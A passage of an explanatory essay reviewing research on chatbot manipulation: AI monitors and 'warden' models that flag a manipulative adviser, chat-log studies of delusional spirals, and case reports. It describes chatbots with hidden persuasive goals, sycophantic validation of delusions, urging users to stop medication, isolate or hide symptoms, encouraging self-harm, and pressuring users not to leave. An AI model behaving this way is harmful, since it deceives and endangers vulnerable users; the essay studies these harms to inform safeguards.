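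A warning can also appear at the moment a chatbot tries to steer someone. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a program that monitors a conversation in real time and shows an animated dog beside it. When the program detects one of five manipulative patterns, such as flattery or favouring a brand, the dog barks and a message invites the user to think again.

In one experiment, 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them ten times. Those without any protection followed 71.7% of the suggestions it steered them toward, while those who saw alerts they could dismiss followed 53.7%. The clearest example was a choice between two hotels, in which the chatbot praised the one with the higher price and the lower rating. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw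 the alerts.

The researchers had expected alerts to work better if people had to write a reply before continuing, but people in that group followed 63.0% of the suggestions, which was not significantly different from the rate in either the unprotected group or the group with simple alerts. Two other groups received a briefing on the five patterns before they began, and people in one of these groups also wrote an example of manipulation. Both groups followed about 60% of the suggestions. The difference from the unprotected group could also be chance, but with only 30 people in each group, this result does not contradict the finding that a warning beforehand can help.

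In the group with simple alerts, the program missed about one of the ten scripted manipulations and flagged about four of the 18 ordinary messages, so roughly a third of its alerts were false by this count. The 18-point reduction covers only suggestions that the chatbot promoted through manipulation, so it does not show whether people also rejected good ones.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found a larger effect with a more detailed interface called DISARM. Each of their 488 participants chose a question they were fairly unsure about and asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, these participants saw tags on its manipulative replies and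 could open each tag to see which words were suspect and what aim they might serve.

Unprotected participants moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Those protected by DISARM moved 3.3 points, 78% less. Participants' confidence in their answers rose by about 11 points in both groups, so DISARM did not reduce it.

This result shows what DISARM can do when it has nearly perfect information. The chatbot planned each manipulation before writing its reply, and the interface took its tags from that plan rather than from an analysis of the conversation. An AI classifier that tried to detect the tactics from the text alone agreed with human judges hardly more than chance would predict, and the two judges agreed only moderately with each other. A company could show users its own chatbot's plan if the chatbot had one, but a sycophantic adviser might flatter without planning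 to, and an outside monitor would have only the text. The study also tested the notice, the tags and a summary panel together, so the notice alone might account for much of the effect.

### A second model, and the cost of doubting honest advice

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) measured the downsides of protection when the adviser is honest. Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI adviser: which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board, and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of these, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. Half of the conditions added a second AI model, called a warden, which read the conversation and could send the participant private advice but could not block the adviser's messages.

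Advisers with a hidden goal succeeded in 65.4% of decisions without the second model and 30.4% with it. The reduction was 45 percentage points for investments and 39 for file access, but only 19 for hiring, where the difference could be due to chance. When the adviser was honest, the second model made participants 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the decision that suited the task. It sometimes treated an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the participant. In the investment task, it encouraged some people to worry about the worst case when the honest adviser was recommending the best average return. Some of the losses were mild, because people who became wary of giving the coding assistant a whole folder usually offered it particular files instead.

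Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often advisers manipulate. Suppose that following manipulative advice and rejecting good advice do equal harm, and let *m* be the share of decisions in which the adviser is manipulative. The second model then does more good than harm if

$$35.0\,m>8.6\,(1-m),\quad\text{so}\quad m>0.20$$

If only 5% of 1,000 decisions involved a manipulative adviser, the second model would prevent about 18 bad decisions and spoil about 82 good ones. It would still be worth using if each bad decision did at least five times as much harm as each spoiled one. This threshold is rough because the 8.6-point figure comes from a small sample, but it suggests using a second model for decisions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resigning or transferring a large sum, and not for choosing a dinner recipe.

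Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations with AI models in place of users. Weak second models reduced the adviser's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, almost as much as the strongest, which reduced it to 10.8%. If this holds for people, they could run a small monitor on their own computers and avoid sending private conversations to another company. However, the simulated users often decided differently from real ones.

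A monitoring program can also mislead users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that its comments on another program's messages are a second layer of persuasion, and that whoever runs it could learn which users are easiest to steer, so they want outsiders to audit it. For someone who already trusts one AI adviser too much, a second one is a weaker safeguard than a person because it has access only to what appears in the conversation.

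### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

These experiments give reasons to doubt the common assumption that people will be safe from manipulation once they can spot it. In the study with the barking dog, participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The simple alerts reduced compliance without increasing the number of flags or participants' awareness afterwards that the chatbot had manipulated them. Participants may have picked the better hotel because the alert made them pause.

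With the books, by contrast, labels roughly doubled buyers' average score for identifying the promoted titles, from 18% to 35%, but hardly changed what they chose. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tobias Werner and colleagues, in which people who had correctly noticed that an assistant was steering them still frequently took the option it promoted. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own study, people who were better at judging misinformation flagged slightly more messages but followed just as many suggestions. People who trusted AI more followed more suggestions, although the researchers measured trust only afterwards.

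Flattery was especially hard to resist. Participants flagged only 4% of the flattering messages and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with them, the highest rate for any of the five patterns. They more often flagged messages in which the chatbot claimed human experiences, such as remembering the smell of bread, but still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them.

One explanation is that learning about an adviser's bias does not tell people which option is better. A buyer who knows that a novel is sponsored may still think it sounds good. People may also feel awkward about rejecting an adviser. Smith and colleagues cite research in which disclosing a bias made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. With DISARM, participants thought much less of the chatbot's ethics and intentions, but their plans to act on its advice changed less. They challenged its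 motives in only 4.6% of their messages and simply continued the conversation in 40.5%.

A person who resolves to stop using a chatbot once it becomes manipulative must therefore notice the manipulation and then act on it, and she may manage one without the other. A bank hold or a fixed appointment with her sister requires neither. The alerts changed behavior without any measurable gain in understanding, so their benefit may not last when the alerts are absent.

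### Answering before the AI does

The protection closest to precommitment is requiring people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. It is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people to make them think rather than accept the first plausible suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or must name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

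In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such interruptions reduced people's reliance on wrong AI recommendations more than explaining the recommendations did. However, people tended to give the least favourable ratings to the designs that protected them best. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard (those with a high "need for cognition").

People who are willing to think hard may need the protection least. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI assistant argued for right or wrong answers to quiz questions, and participants who were less willing to think hard were easier to persuade. Expertise in the subject seemed to help less than willingness to think. All participants had answered the questions before they met the assistant, but this was not enough to stop it from persuading many of them to accept wrong answers. The experiments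 can't show whether answering first helped at all, because they had no group that skipped this step.

Experts who answer first also move towards the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and gave a final figure. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{AI estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

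The experts gave the AI's estimate an average weight of 0.51. A weight of 0.5 means moving halfway to the AI's estimate, as when an expert goes from 40% to 50% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60%. The experts moved whether the AI's estimate was better or worse than their own, and they moved further under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible, since two estimates are often better than one.

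*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) helps explain why answering first may change people's behavior without making them more accurate. It reanalyses an experiment in which participants predicted whether people would be re-arrested, either before seeing the AI's prediction or while seeing it. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. The reanalysis found that people who answered first came closer to relying on the AI the right amount, but were not necessarily better at telling when it was right. For example, if the AI is the better judge in seven cases out of ten, a person who follows it in seven cases relies on it the right amount, but she will still make mistakes if those are not the same seven cases.

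Forcing has also failed outright. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients with help from a biased AI. Three kinds of forcing did not reduce the effect of the AI's bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The mandatory written replies to the barking dog showed no clear benefit either. Interruptions can also get in the way of the work. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists made provisional decisions before seeing an AI's reading of a scan. The paper suggests that AI help may be most useful when it disrupts their work least.

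Whether it helps to work without a chatbot first depends heavily on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read conflicting documents about a civic decision and write an essay defending a choice. Some had 10 minutes and others had 30. Within each group, participants could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or not at all.

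Among people given 30 minutes, those who began on their own wrote better essays and remembered the documents better than those who had the chatbot from the start. With 10 minutes, early access to the chatbot led to better essays. Extra time did little for people who had the chatbot from the start. People who never had it also did well with 30 minutes, which suggests that the benefit came from the time spent thinking alone. Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same in every group, so they probably would not have noticed the difference.

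This supports a rule of working alone first on decisions that can wait. Before asking the chatbot how many customers to expect, the woman with the bicycle plan could spend an evening making her own estimate and add it to the dated note she leaves with her sister. No trial has tested whether such a note makes people harder to mislead.

### Brief contact and borrowed protections

| Study | Protection and timing | Who acts | Main outcome | Length of contact |
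|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Warning beforehand | User reads it and stays alert | 48% less attitude change | One conversation |
| Maertens and colleagues | Inoculation before misinformation | User has to remember it | Text effect fell by half in 8 days | Up to about 29 days |
| Salvi and colleagues | Notice beforehand and labels throughout | Seller discloses, buyer adjusts | 61.2% to 55.5% chose sponsored books, possibly chance | About 11 minutes |
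| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Alerts during the conversation | Monitoring program, then user | Compliance fell from 71.7% to 53.7% | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Smith and colleagues | Notice and tags from the third reply | Interface shows the chatbot's plan | 78% less belief shift | About 30 minutes |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Private advice during the conversation | Second AI model, then user | Steering success fell from 65.4% to 30.4% | Four short conversations |
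| *To Trust or to Think* | Forced thinking around each decision | Software interrupts, user thinks | Less reliance on wrong advice | Single decisions |
| Zhi and colleagues | Working alone first | Software withholds the chatbot | Better essays with enough time, worse without | 10 or 30 minutes |

The percentages in the table can't be compared directly, because the studies measured different outcomes and used chatbots of different strength. Each chatbot experiment lasted a single sitting, and only the misinformation research followed people for weeks. None of the participants had spent months with an adviser they had come to rely on, so the results apply best to the early stage, when people still have their own views and sources.

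In most of the experiments, researchers also chose the protection and kept it running. Nobody tested whether participants would have kept it in place themselves. In the savings and smoking trials, most people declined the commitment they were offered. Alerts would not protect users who switched them off.

Alerts may also become less effective over time. Smith and colleagues note that people get used to repeated warnings, and a dog that barks falsely at one in five ordinary messages would probably annoy someone who talks to a chatbot every evening. The users who trust the chatbot most would have the least reason to put up with the dog, and in the dog study they also followed more of the chatbot's steered suggestions.

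## What chat logs and case reports show, and how far the comparison with groups holds

Experiments have followed chatbot users for a couple of months at most, but some people have saved conversations that run to tens of thousands of messages. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, had suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot.

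The researchers advertised for volunteers, and journalists who had investigated some of the cases referred more people. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. The researchers left out eight logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusion. Every log in the study therefore contains delusional thinking, so the study can show what happens in a delusional spiral, but not how often spirals happen or how these conversations differ from ordinary ones.

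### What the chatbots wrote

About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half involved the idea that the AI was sentient. Three users felt that someone was watching them. One killed himself while messaging the chatbot.

Moore and colleagues used a language model to label every message against 28 categories, and its labels matched those of human judges on 78% of a test sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages had at least one sycophantic feature. That figure overstates the problem because it counts summarizing what the user had just said, which a good listener also does. More worryingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot called a user's insight the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". In 21% of messages, the chatbot implied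 that it was conscious or had feelings.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. Conversations also tended to go on longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient. Affection may keep people talking, but people who already plan to talk for a long time may also become more affectionate. Most conversations were short, with a median of 14 messages.

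The chatbots were least reliable when users were in crisis. In response to 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, they discouraged it or pointed to outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted it about 10% of the time. When users wrote of wanting to hurt others, the chatbots discouraged violence only about 17% of the time.

### Which influence lasted

A chatbot that repeats a user's delusion may be reinforcing it or only echoing it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart in *The Dynamics of Delusion* by studying the order of 390,447 messages, apparently from the same 19 people. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs.

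In the researchers' model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades. If it starts at strength β and fades at rate λ, the amount left after *n* turns is

$$\beta e^{-\lambda n}$$

The model estimates this separately for four kinds of influence. The last column of the table shows how much the average accumulated influence multiplies the odds that the next message endorses a delusion.

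| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until half has faded | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message has a large immediate effect on the chatbot, but only 6% of that effect is left after three turns, compared with 10% for a chatbot's message to a user. The chatbot's influence on the user therefore lasts longer, but half of it still fades in less than one turn. Influence builds up because new delusional messages keep arriving before the effect of the old ones has gone. The model covers only effects within a conversation, so it doesn't explain how a belief survives for weeks.

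Overall, the strongest effect was the chatbot's influence on itself. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so once it has called a theory revolutionary, its next replies tend to build on that claim.

A model that included the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs much better than one that left it out. This is evidence of a feedback loop, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. Someone who is becoming manic may write more and more delusional messages however the chatbot replies. Only an experiment could rule this out, and Mehta and colleagues point out that deliberately reinforcing people's delusions would be unethical.

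If the chatbot's own earlier messages sustain the delusion, starting a new conversation should help. But some of the users in these logs tried to prevent a fresh start by writing messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next. They pasted these messages into each new conversation and then tested whether it was still the same chatbot. A memory feature that carries old conversations forward could have a similar effect without any effort from the user.

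### Two users who suspected flattery

Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets before he asked it in May 2025 about the theory that reality is a simulation. Kashmir Hill reported his case in the New York Times the following month. The chatbot persuaded him that he was trapped in a false world, and on its advice he stopped taking prescribed medication and cut contact with friends and family. When he eventually suspected that it was flattering him and demanded the truth, it replied that it had lied to him and manipulated him, that it had done the same to 12 other people, and that it had now reformed. It urged him to expose the deception, and he contacted OpenAI and journalists. His suspicion had changed the delusion but not ended it. He believed the confession too, and when Hill's article appeared, he was still talking to ChatGPT and thought he had to protect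 a sentient AI.

The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* recounts how Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT about pi after his son asked him to explain it. Eight hours into the conversation, he asked whether he was crazy. ChatGPT told him that he sounded like someone asking questions at the edges of human understanding. Over the next few weeks, he became convinced that he had found a world-changing mathematical theory. He wrote to warn the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, but neither replied. He stopped eating, his work suffered and he saw less of his sons.

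According to the New York Times, Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. The spiral finally ended when he described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, in a new conversation, and Gemini replied that the theory had close to zero chance of being true. Gemini had no record of weeks of praise to stay consistent with. This fits what Mehta and colleagues found, though we can't conclude from a single case that this was the reason.

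Brooks then confronted ChatGPT, which told him that its first priority was to keep users engaged at all costs. Neither this nor the confession to Torres is good evidence about how the system works. A language model has no special access to its developer's aims, and agreeing with an angry accusation is another form of sycophancy. Both men noticed the problem and asked a sensible question about it, but they asked the adviser they suspected. These cases make it less surprising that even suspicious users remain exposed in the Bayesian model of spirals. Someone who wants a reality check could decide beforehand which person or other source will provide it.

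### How often this happens

Chandra and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths. By April the number of cases had reached 376, according to an investigation by The Observer, republished as the Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026). People report these cases themselves, so the increase may reflect publicity as well as new cases.

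The count is also a poor guide to how common such cases are among chatbot users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, or 0.07%, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The company has not disclosed how it defines or detects these signs, and some of these people would have been ill without a chatbot.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of ordinary use, covers more than delusion. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for their potential to disempower the user. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For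 example, a chatbot might agree with a user that his neighbours are persecuting him, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write every text message that a user sends to a date.

Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, which was the most common severe type. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability.

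A rate per conversation can't be read as a rate per person. If severe cases occurred at random in one conversation in 1,000, someone who had one conversation with the chatbot every night for six months would have about a 16% chance of at least one. In practice, severe cases are probably concentrated among fewer people, who each have many. The tool also rated each transcript separately, so it could miss a change that took months. Each of the woman's conversations about her bicycle business, for example, might look harmless by itself.

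The researchers usually could not observe what a user believed or did afterwards, so in most cases they could identify only potential harm. A user who receives a script for a difficult message, for example, may rewrite it or never send it. The researchers did find some evidence of actual harm. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that the chatbot had validated, and others, including one who wrote "it wasn't me", regretted sending messages that it had drafted.

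In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A user's satisfaction at the end of a conversation is therefore a poor sign that the conversation was safe. Such a pattern would be expected if training on user approval encourages this behaviour, but the people who rate conversations may be unusual, and some may have good reasons to want firm advice. The share of risky conversations in this set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

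### When users say goodbye

Some chatbots also press people to stay in a conversation. Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. The chatbots answered about two in five with an emotionally manipulative reply. Some acted hurt that the user was leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret or a photograph that the user would miss, and some described grabbing the user by the arm. One of the six apps did none of this, so companies can avoid it.

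The team then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people who received the most effective replies engaged up to 14 times as much as those who received a neutral farewell. People usually write almost nothing after saying goodbye, so this could still mean only a few messages. They stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and the clumsier tactics made them more inclined to give up the app. The study shows that emotional pressure can prolong a conversation, but not that it can keep someone in a relationship with a chatbot for months.

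A person could decide in advance when a conversation will end and set the phone to close the app at that time, so that the decision doesn't depend on how the chatbot responds to a goodbye.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists often call these episodes "AI psychosis". *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) argues against the term. One published definition covers any psychological symptom that begins or worsens after heavy use of AI, which would include an anxious person who worries more and sleeps less but can still tell what is real. The paper also argues that a delusion's subject is a poor guide to the illness behind it. Someone with schizophrenia and someone with Alzheimer's disease may both think that the neighbours are spying on them, but they need different treatment. Two people who believe that a chatbot is alive may likewise have different illnesses, or none.

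Nielsen and Osler propose a different idea, "existential drift", in which a person gradually settles into a private world but still feels in touch with a shared one because someone always seems to be answering. This can happen without psychosis or even a delusion. It is close to epistemic capture, and it fits the woman with the bicycle plan much better than a psychiatric label does. A warning about "psychosis" might even reassure her, since she would not see herself in it.

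The more important dispute is about cause. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) think anyone could get into a feedback loop with a chatbot, but that some people are at greater risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and lonely people may use chatbots more and have fewer people to correct them.

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of vulnerability with simulated users, each imitating a real person's posts on Reddit. Delusional language increased over 34 turns for users modelled on people who often posted in forums about experiences such as paranoia or hearing voices. It stayed level or declined for users modelled on people who posted about subjects such as cooking or engineering. This suggests that prior vulnerability matters, but the simulated users were language models working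 from five old posts each, and the study did not observe changes in any real person's beliefs.

Some case reports involve people with no known history of mental illness. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who used ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and then for advice on self-development. Within eight weeks he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market well enough to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. He wrote to several politicians and later entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving the ward, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

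The lack of a history does not show that the chatbot caused the illness. A first manic episode often occurs in a person's twenties, and mania can make someone write to a chatbot all night. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) raise the same question about the cases reported in the media, which could be new illnesses or existing ones that got worse. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman who, after several sleepless days and heavy chatbot use, came to believe she could reach a digital version of her dead brother. The chatbot told her that the door was waiting for her to knock again. Grief, lack of sleep and the chatbot's replies may all have contributed.

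Two other findings make it harder to argue that chatbots are irrelevant. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that people with AI-associated delusions are older than people usually are at a first psychosis, so many had reached middle age without such an illness. The age difference could also arise because older people are more likely to report their cases. Different chatbots also respond very differently to the same delusion. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an assistant who graded the conversations noted that GPT-4o had claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me", while GPT-5 generally calmed things down. The Pulitzer Center page describes a test by Luke Nicholls in which Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro validated a simulated user's delusions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did not, and they responded more safely as the conversation grew more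 disturbing. These tests measured what chatbots write, not how they affect users, and newer models have replaced all of those tested.

On this evidence, chatbots probably sustain and worsen some delusions, but it is unclear how often they start them. People who have had psychosis or mania have a stronger reason than others to arrange safeguards. The cases of Brooks and of Østergaard's patient suggest that people without such a history should not assume they are immune.

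### Chatbots and high-demand groups, feature by feature

Members of the Human Line Project told The Hustle that getting out of a delusion was like leaving a cult. The comparison holds for only some features of high-demand groups.

| Feature | In high-demand groups | With chatbots | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Members approach people, sometimes hiding who they are | Users come by themselves, usually for an ordinary task | Partly observed |
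| Affection | Warm attention from members | Declarations of friendship or love | Observed |
| Isolation | Limits on outside friends, supervised visits | Some chatbots urge it but none can enforce it | Partly observed |
| Control of information | Forbidden reading, constant company | Contrary evidence dismissed but still available | Partly observed |
| Peer pressure | Everyone nearby seems to agree | Most users talk alone | Absent |
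| Leader's intent | A leader may want obedience, work or money | Companies gain from use, with no sign that they want users to hold these beliefs | Partly observed |
| Sanctions | Shunning, threats, retaliation | No punishment for stopping | Absent |
| Exit cost | Loss of family, home, work or salvation | Grief, shame and the loss of a great purpose | Partly observed |

Chatbot users can be drawn in along a similar path to group recruits, but the method differs. Torres started with spreadsheets, Brooks with pi and Molko with a dinner invitation, and each ended up somewhere he had not intended to go. Nobody, however, had planned the route for Torres or Brooks. The closest parallel to a recruiter comes from "spiralism", a set of mystical beliefs about AI consciousness that appears in many people's conversations. Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, relays an AI researcher's view that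 chatbots recruited users to spread these ideas. Many of the resulting accounts attracted little or no attention.

Spiralist users have formed online communities, so some have peers. But none of the evidence shows these peers pressuring doubters, and the logs consist of private conversations. Unlike Barker's Amy, someone alone with a chatbot has only the chatbot to contradict, though they may hear from it more than from any person.

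Reports of chatbots encouraging isolation are more troubling. Among the cases collected in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), one chatbot encouraged a user to cut off people who were helping, and another told a user to stop taking his medication and described his parents as dangerous. Brooks's chatbot told him that other people just didn't understand. These messages resemble what Molko heard about his parents, but the Church could also put a member in the room during their visits, which a chatbot cannot do. Nobody has measured how often chatbots give this advice or how often users follow it.

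A chatbot also has limited control over the information its user can find. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), a study of complaints on Reddit, quotes a user who asked ChatGPT for research on both sides of a dispute. ChatGPT said there was none on the conservative side. The user searched elsewhere and found many peer-reviewed papers, which ChatGPT then dismissed as outdated even though its own sources were older. The user had to think of making that search but was able to do it, while a member of a strict commune might have had no way to.

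Whether anyone intends the influence depends on what counts as intent. Companies benefit when people keep using their products, and the farewell messages on companion apps suggest that some chatbots serve that interest at the user's expense. But there is no evidence that OpenAI wanted Brooks to believe his theory. Sharma and colleagues found users who gave the chatbot authority themselves, calling it "Master" or "guru" and asking its permission for everyday decisions, whereas the leader of a high-demand group usually claims that role.

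The comparison with groups is least certain on exit cost, or how hard it is to leave. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, some users held a funeral for it. Human Line Project founder Etienne Brisson's uncle felt empty after his recovery, although he understood that his AI companion had not been sentient. Brooks described the crash from thinking he was a world-saving genius. These losses are real, but they are different from losing a home or being threatened with damnation. Nobody has asked chatbot users Zablocki's question of how much they would need to be paid to leave, or tracked whether the amount rises over time.

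### Which safeguards carry over

An outside contact is as relevant to chatbots as to groups, but the contact has to know about the chatbot. The Observer's investigation describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker who talked to Grok for hours a day and became severely ill. His family took him to several hospitals. They also encouraged him to use his laptop, because it was the only thing that kept him still, and did not suspect that it might be making him worse. When someone joins a commune, his relatives can at least see that he has moved out. The woman with the bicycle plan should tell her sister at the start that she is using a chatbot, and how much.

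Delays before large steps also carry over from groups to AI advisers, but they would have done little for Brooks, whose main losses were in his work and his time with his sons, or for Østergaard's patient, who wrote to politicians. A person could extend the rule to anything that would be embarrassing if wrong, such as contacting the authorities or announcing a discovery. Keeping a job, savings and friends outside is equally useful with groups and AI advisers.

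People who have left can also help. The Human Line Project runs online meetings and a chat server where members are available at all hours, partly so that someone tempted to return to a chatbot can talk to a person instead. Its supporters empathise and look for points of agreement, much as Barker found that group members could discuss their doubts with someone who had no stake in the outcome. No trial has tested whether this support prevents relapses.

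Disclosing the recruiter's identity is the natural remedy for what happened to Molko, but the equivalent disclosure helps chatbot users much less. Brooks knew that he was using ChatGPT and who made it, but he also needed to know how readily it would agree with him.

Time away from a chatbot is also harder to arrange than time away from a group. Some of the people Wright interviewed had left their groups after a period away from the other members, but people carry their phones with them. Brisson's uncle went on talking to his AI companion in a psychiatric hospital, where it told him it would never leave him. Jim also messaged Grok after doctors had detained him, because they did not yet know it was involved and let him keep his devices. An agreement about time away therefore has to specify who will hold the phone or block the app.

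Another way that people leave groups may not be available to chatbot users. Some of the former members Wright studied lost faith when they saw leaders break their own rules. When Torres caught his chatbot in a lie, it responded with a confession, a claim of moral reform and a new mission for him, all in the same conversation. A rule such as "I will stop if it deceives me" therefore needs someone other than the chatbot to judge whether the deception is over.

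Chatbot users, unlike members of a group, may each end up with different beliefs, which makes outside criticism harder to find. A worried recruit to the Unification Church could read its critics or meet former members who had held the same doctrine. Nobody had held Brooks's theory before, so there was no published criticism of it, and the experts best able to judge it had no reason to answer a stranger. People who plan to explore a technical idea with a chatbot could find someone qualified to assess it before they become attached to it. The woman with the bicycle plan already knows such a person, the man who used to run a repair shop.

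An adviser can also change without the user doing anything. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o more flattering, so a careful test in March would have revealed little about how it behaved at the end of April. Users therefore have to repeat any check on whether an adviser will disagree with them, perhaps on the day of their monthly talk with an outside contact.

Chatbots leave a complete written record, which is an advantage over groups. A user can hand over the whole conversation, whereas a former group member has to reconstruct what recruiters said years ago. Brooks's escape suggests that showing the conversation to a second chatbot in a new chat can help, but this is unreliable as the only check. In Nicholls's test, a later version of Gemini told the simulated user to hide his delusions from his family and psychiatrist. It is safer for the user to agree at the outset, before having any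 reason to keep the transcripts private, that a particular person may read them on fixed dates.

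## What laws, institutions and AI companies provide

Some protections have to come from a law, a court or an AI company. The woman with the bicycle plan can ask her sister to read her transcripts, but she can't make a company report how often its chatbot agrees with mistaken users. If someone had too much influence over her when she made a gift, she can't cancel it on her own. Courts and legislatures developed most of these protections for loans, gifts and religious groups, and the main rules on chatbots in Europe and the United States began to apply only in 2025.

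### Telling people whom they are dealing with

Japan's parliament passed a law on soliciting donations in December 2022, five months after a gunman killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe. The gunman blamed the Unification Church for ruining his family, because his mother had given it about 100 million yen. Under the law, any organisation that asks for a donation, religious or not, must make clear who it is and not mislead people about how it will use the money. The law would not have stopped the strangers who invited David Molko to dinner, because they weren't asking for money yet.

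A July 2026 report by a Parliament of Victoria committee in Australia lists three signs of a safe group: people understand what they are joining, they can express doubt without punishment or rejection, and they can leave without losing family, friends, money or safety. An official could check all three without judging the group's beliefs.

Laws on chatbots have mostly required companies to disclose that the chatbot isn't human. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that run AI companions to tell users this when a conversation begins, though they need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the notice only where a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. The European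 Union's AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for a similar disclosure requirement, with an exception where it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI system.

These notices are a poor fit for the woman with the bicycle plan. If she talks to her chatbot for an hour every evening, she will spend about 180 hours with it in six months without reaching the three-hour mark in any one session. Both American laws are about companion chatbots and exempt some business tools, so they may not cover a general chatbot that she uses for planning. The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested, that a chatbot can sound confident without being balanced, would be more useful to her than a reminder that it is a machine.

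### Independent advice and the law of undue influence

In the 1870s, an Englishwoman, Miss Allcard, joined an Anglican sisterhood and gave large sums to its Mother Superior. The rules required the sisters to obey the Mother Superior as the voice of God and forbade them to seek advice from outsiders without her permission. Miss Allcard left in 1879 and sued for her property six years later. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), the Court of Appeal held that a court could cancel gifts made under such influence without independent advice, even though the Mother Superior had not acted dishonestly. But Miss Allcard lost, by two judges to one, because she had waited too long after leaving to sue.

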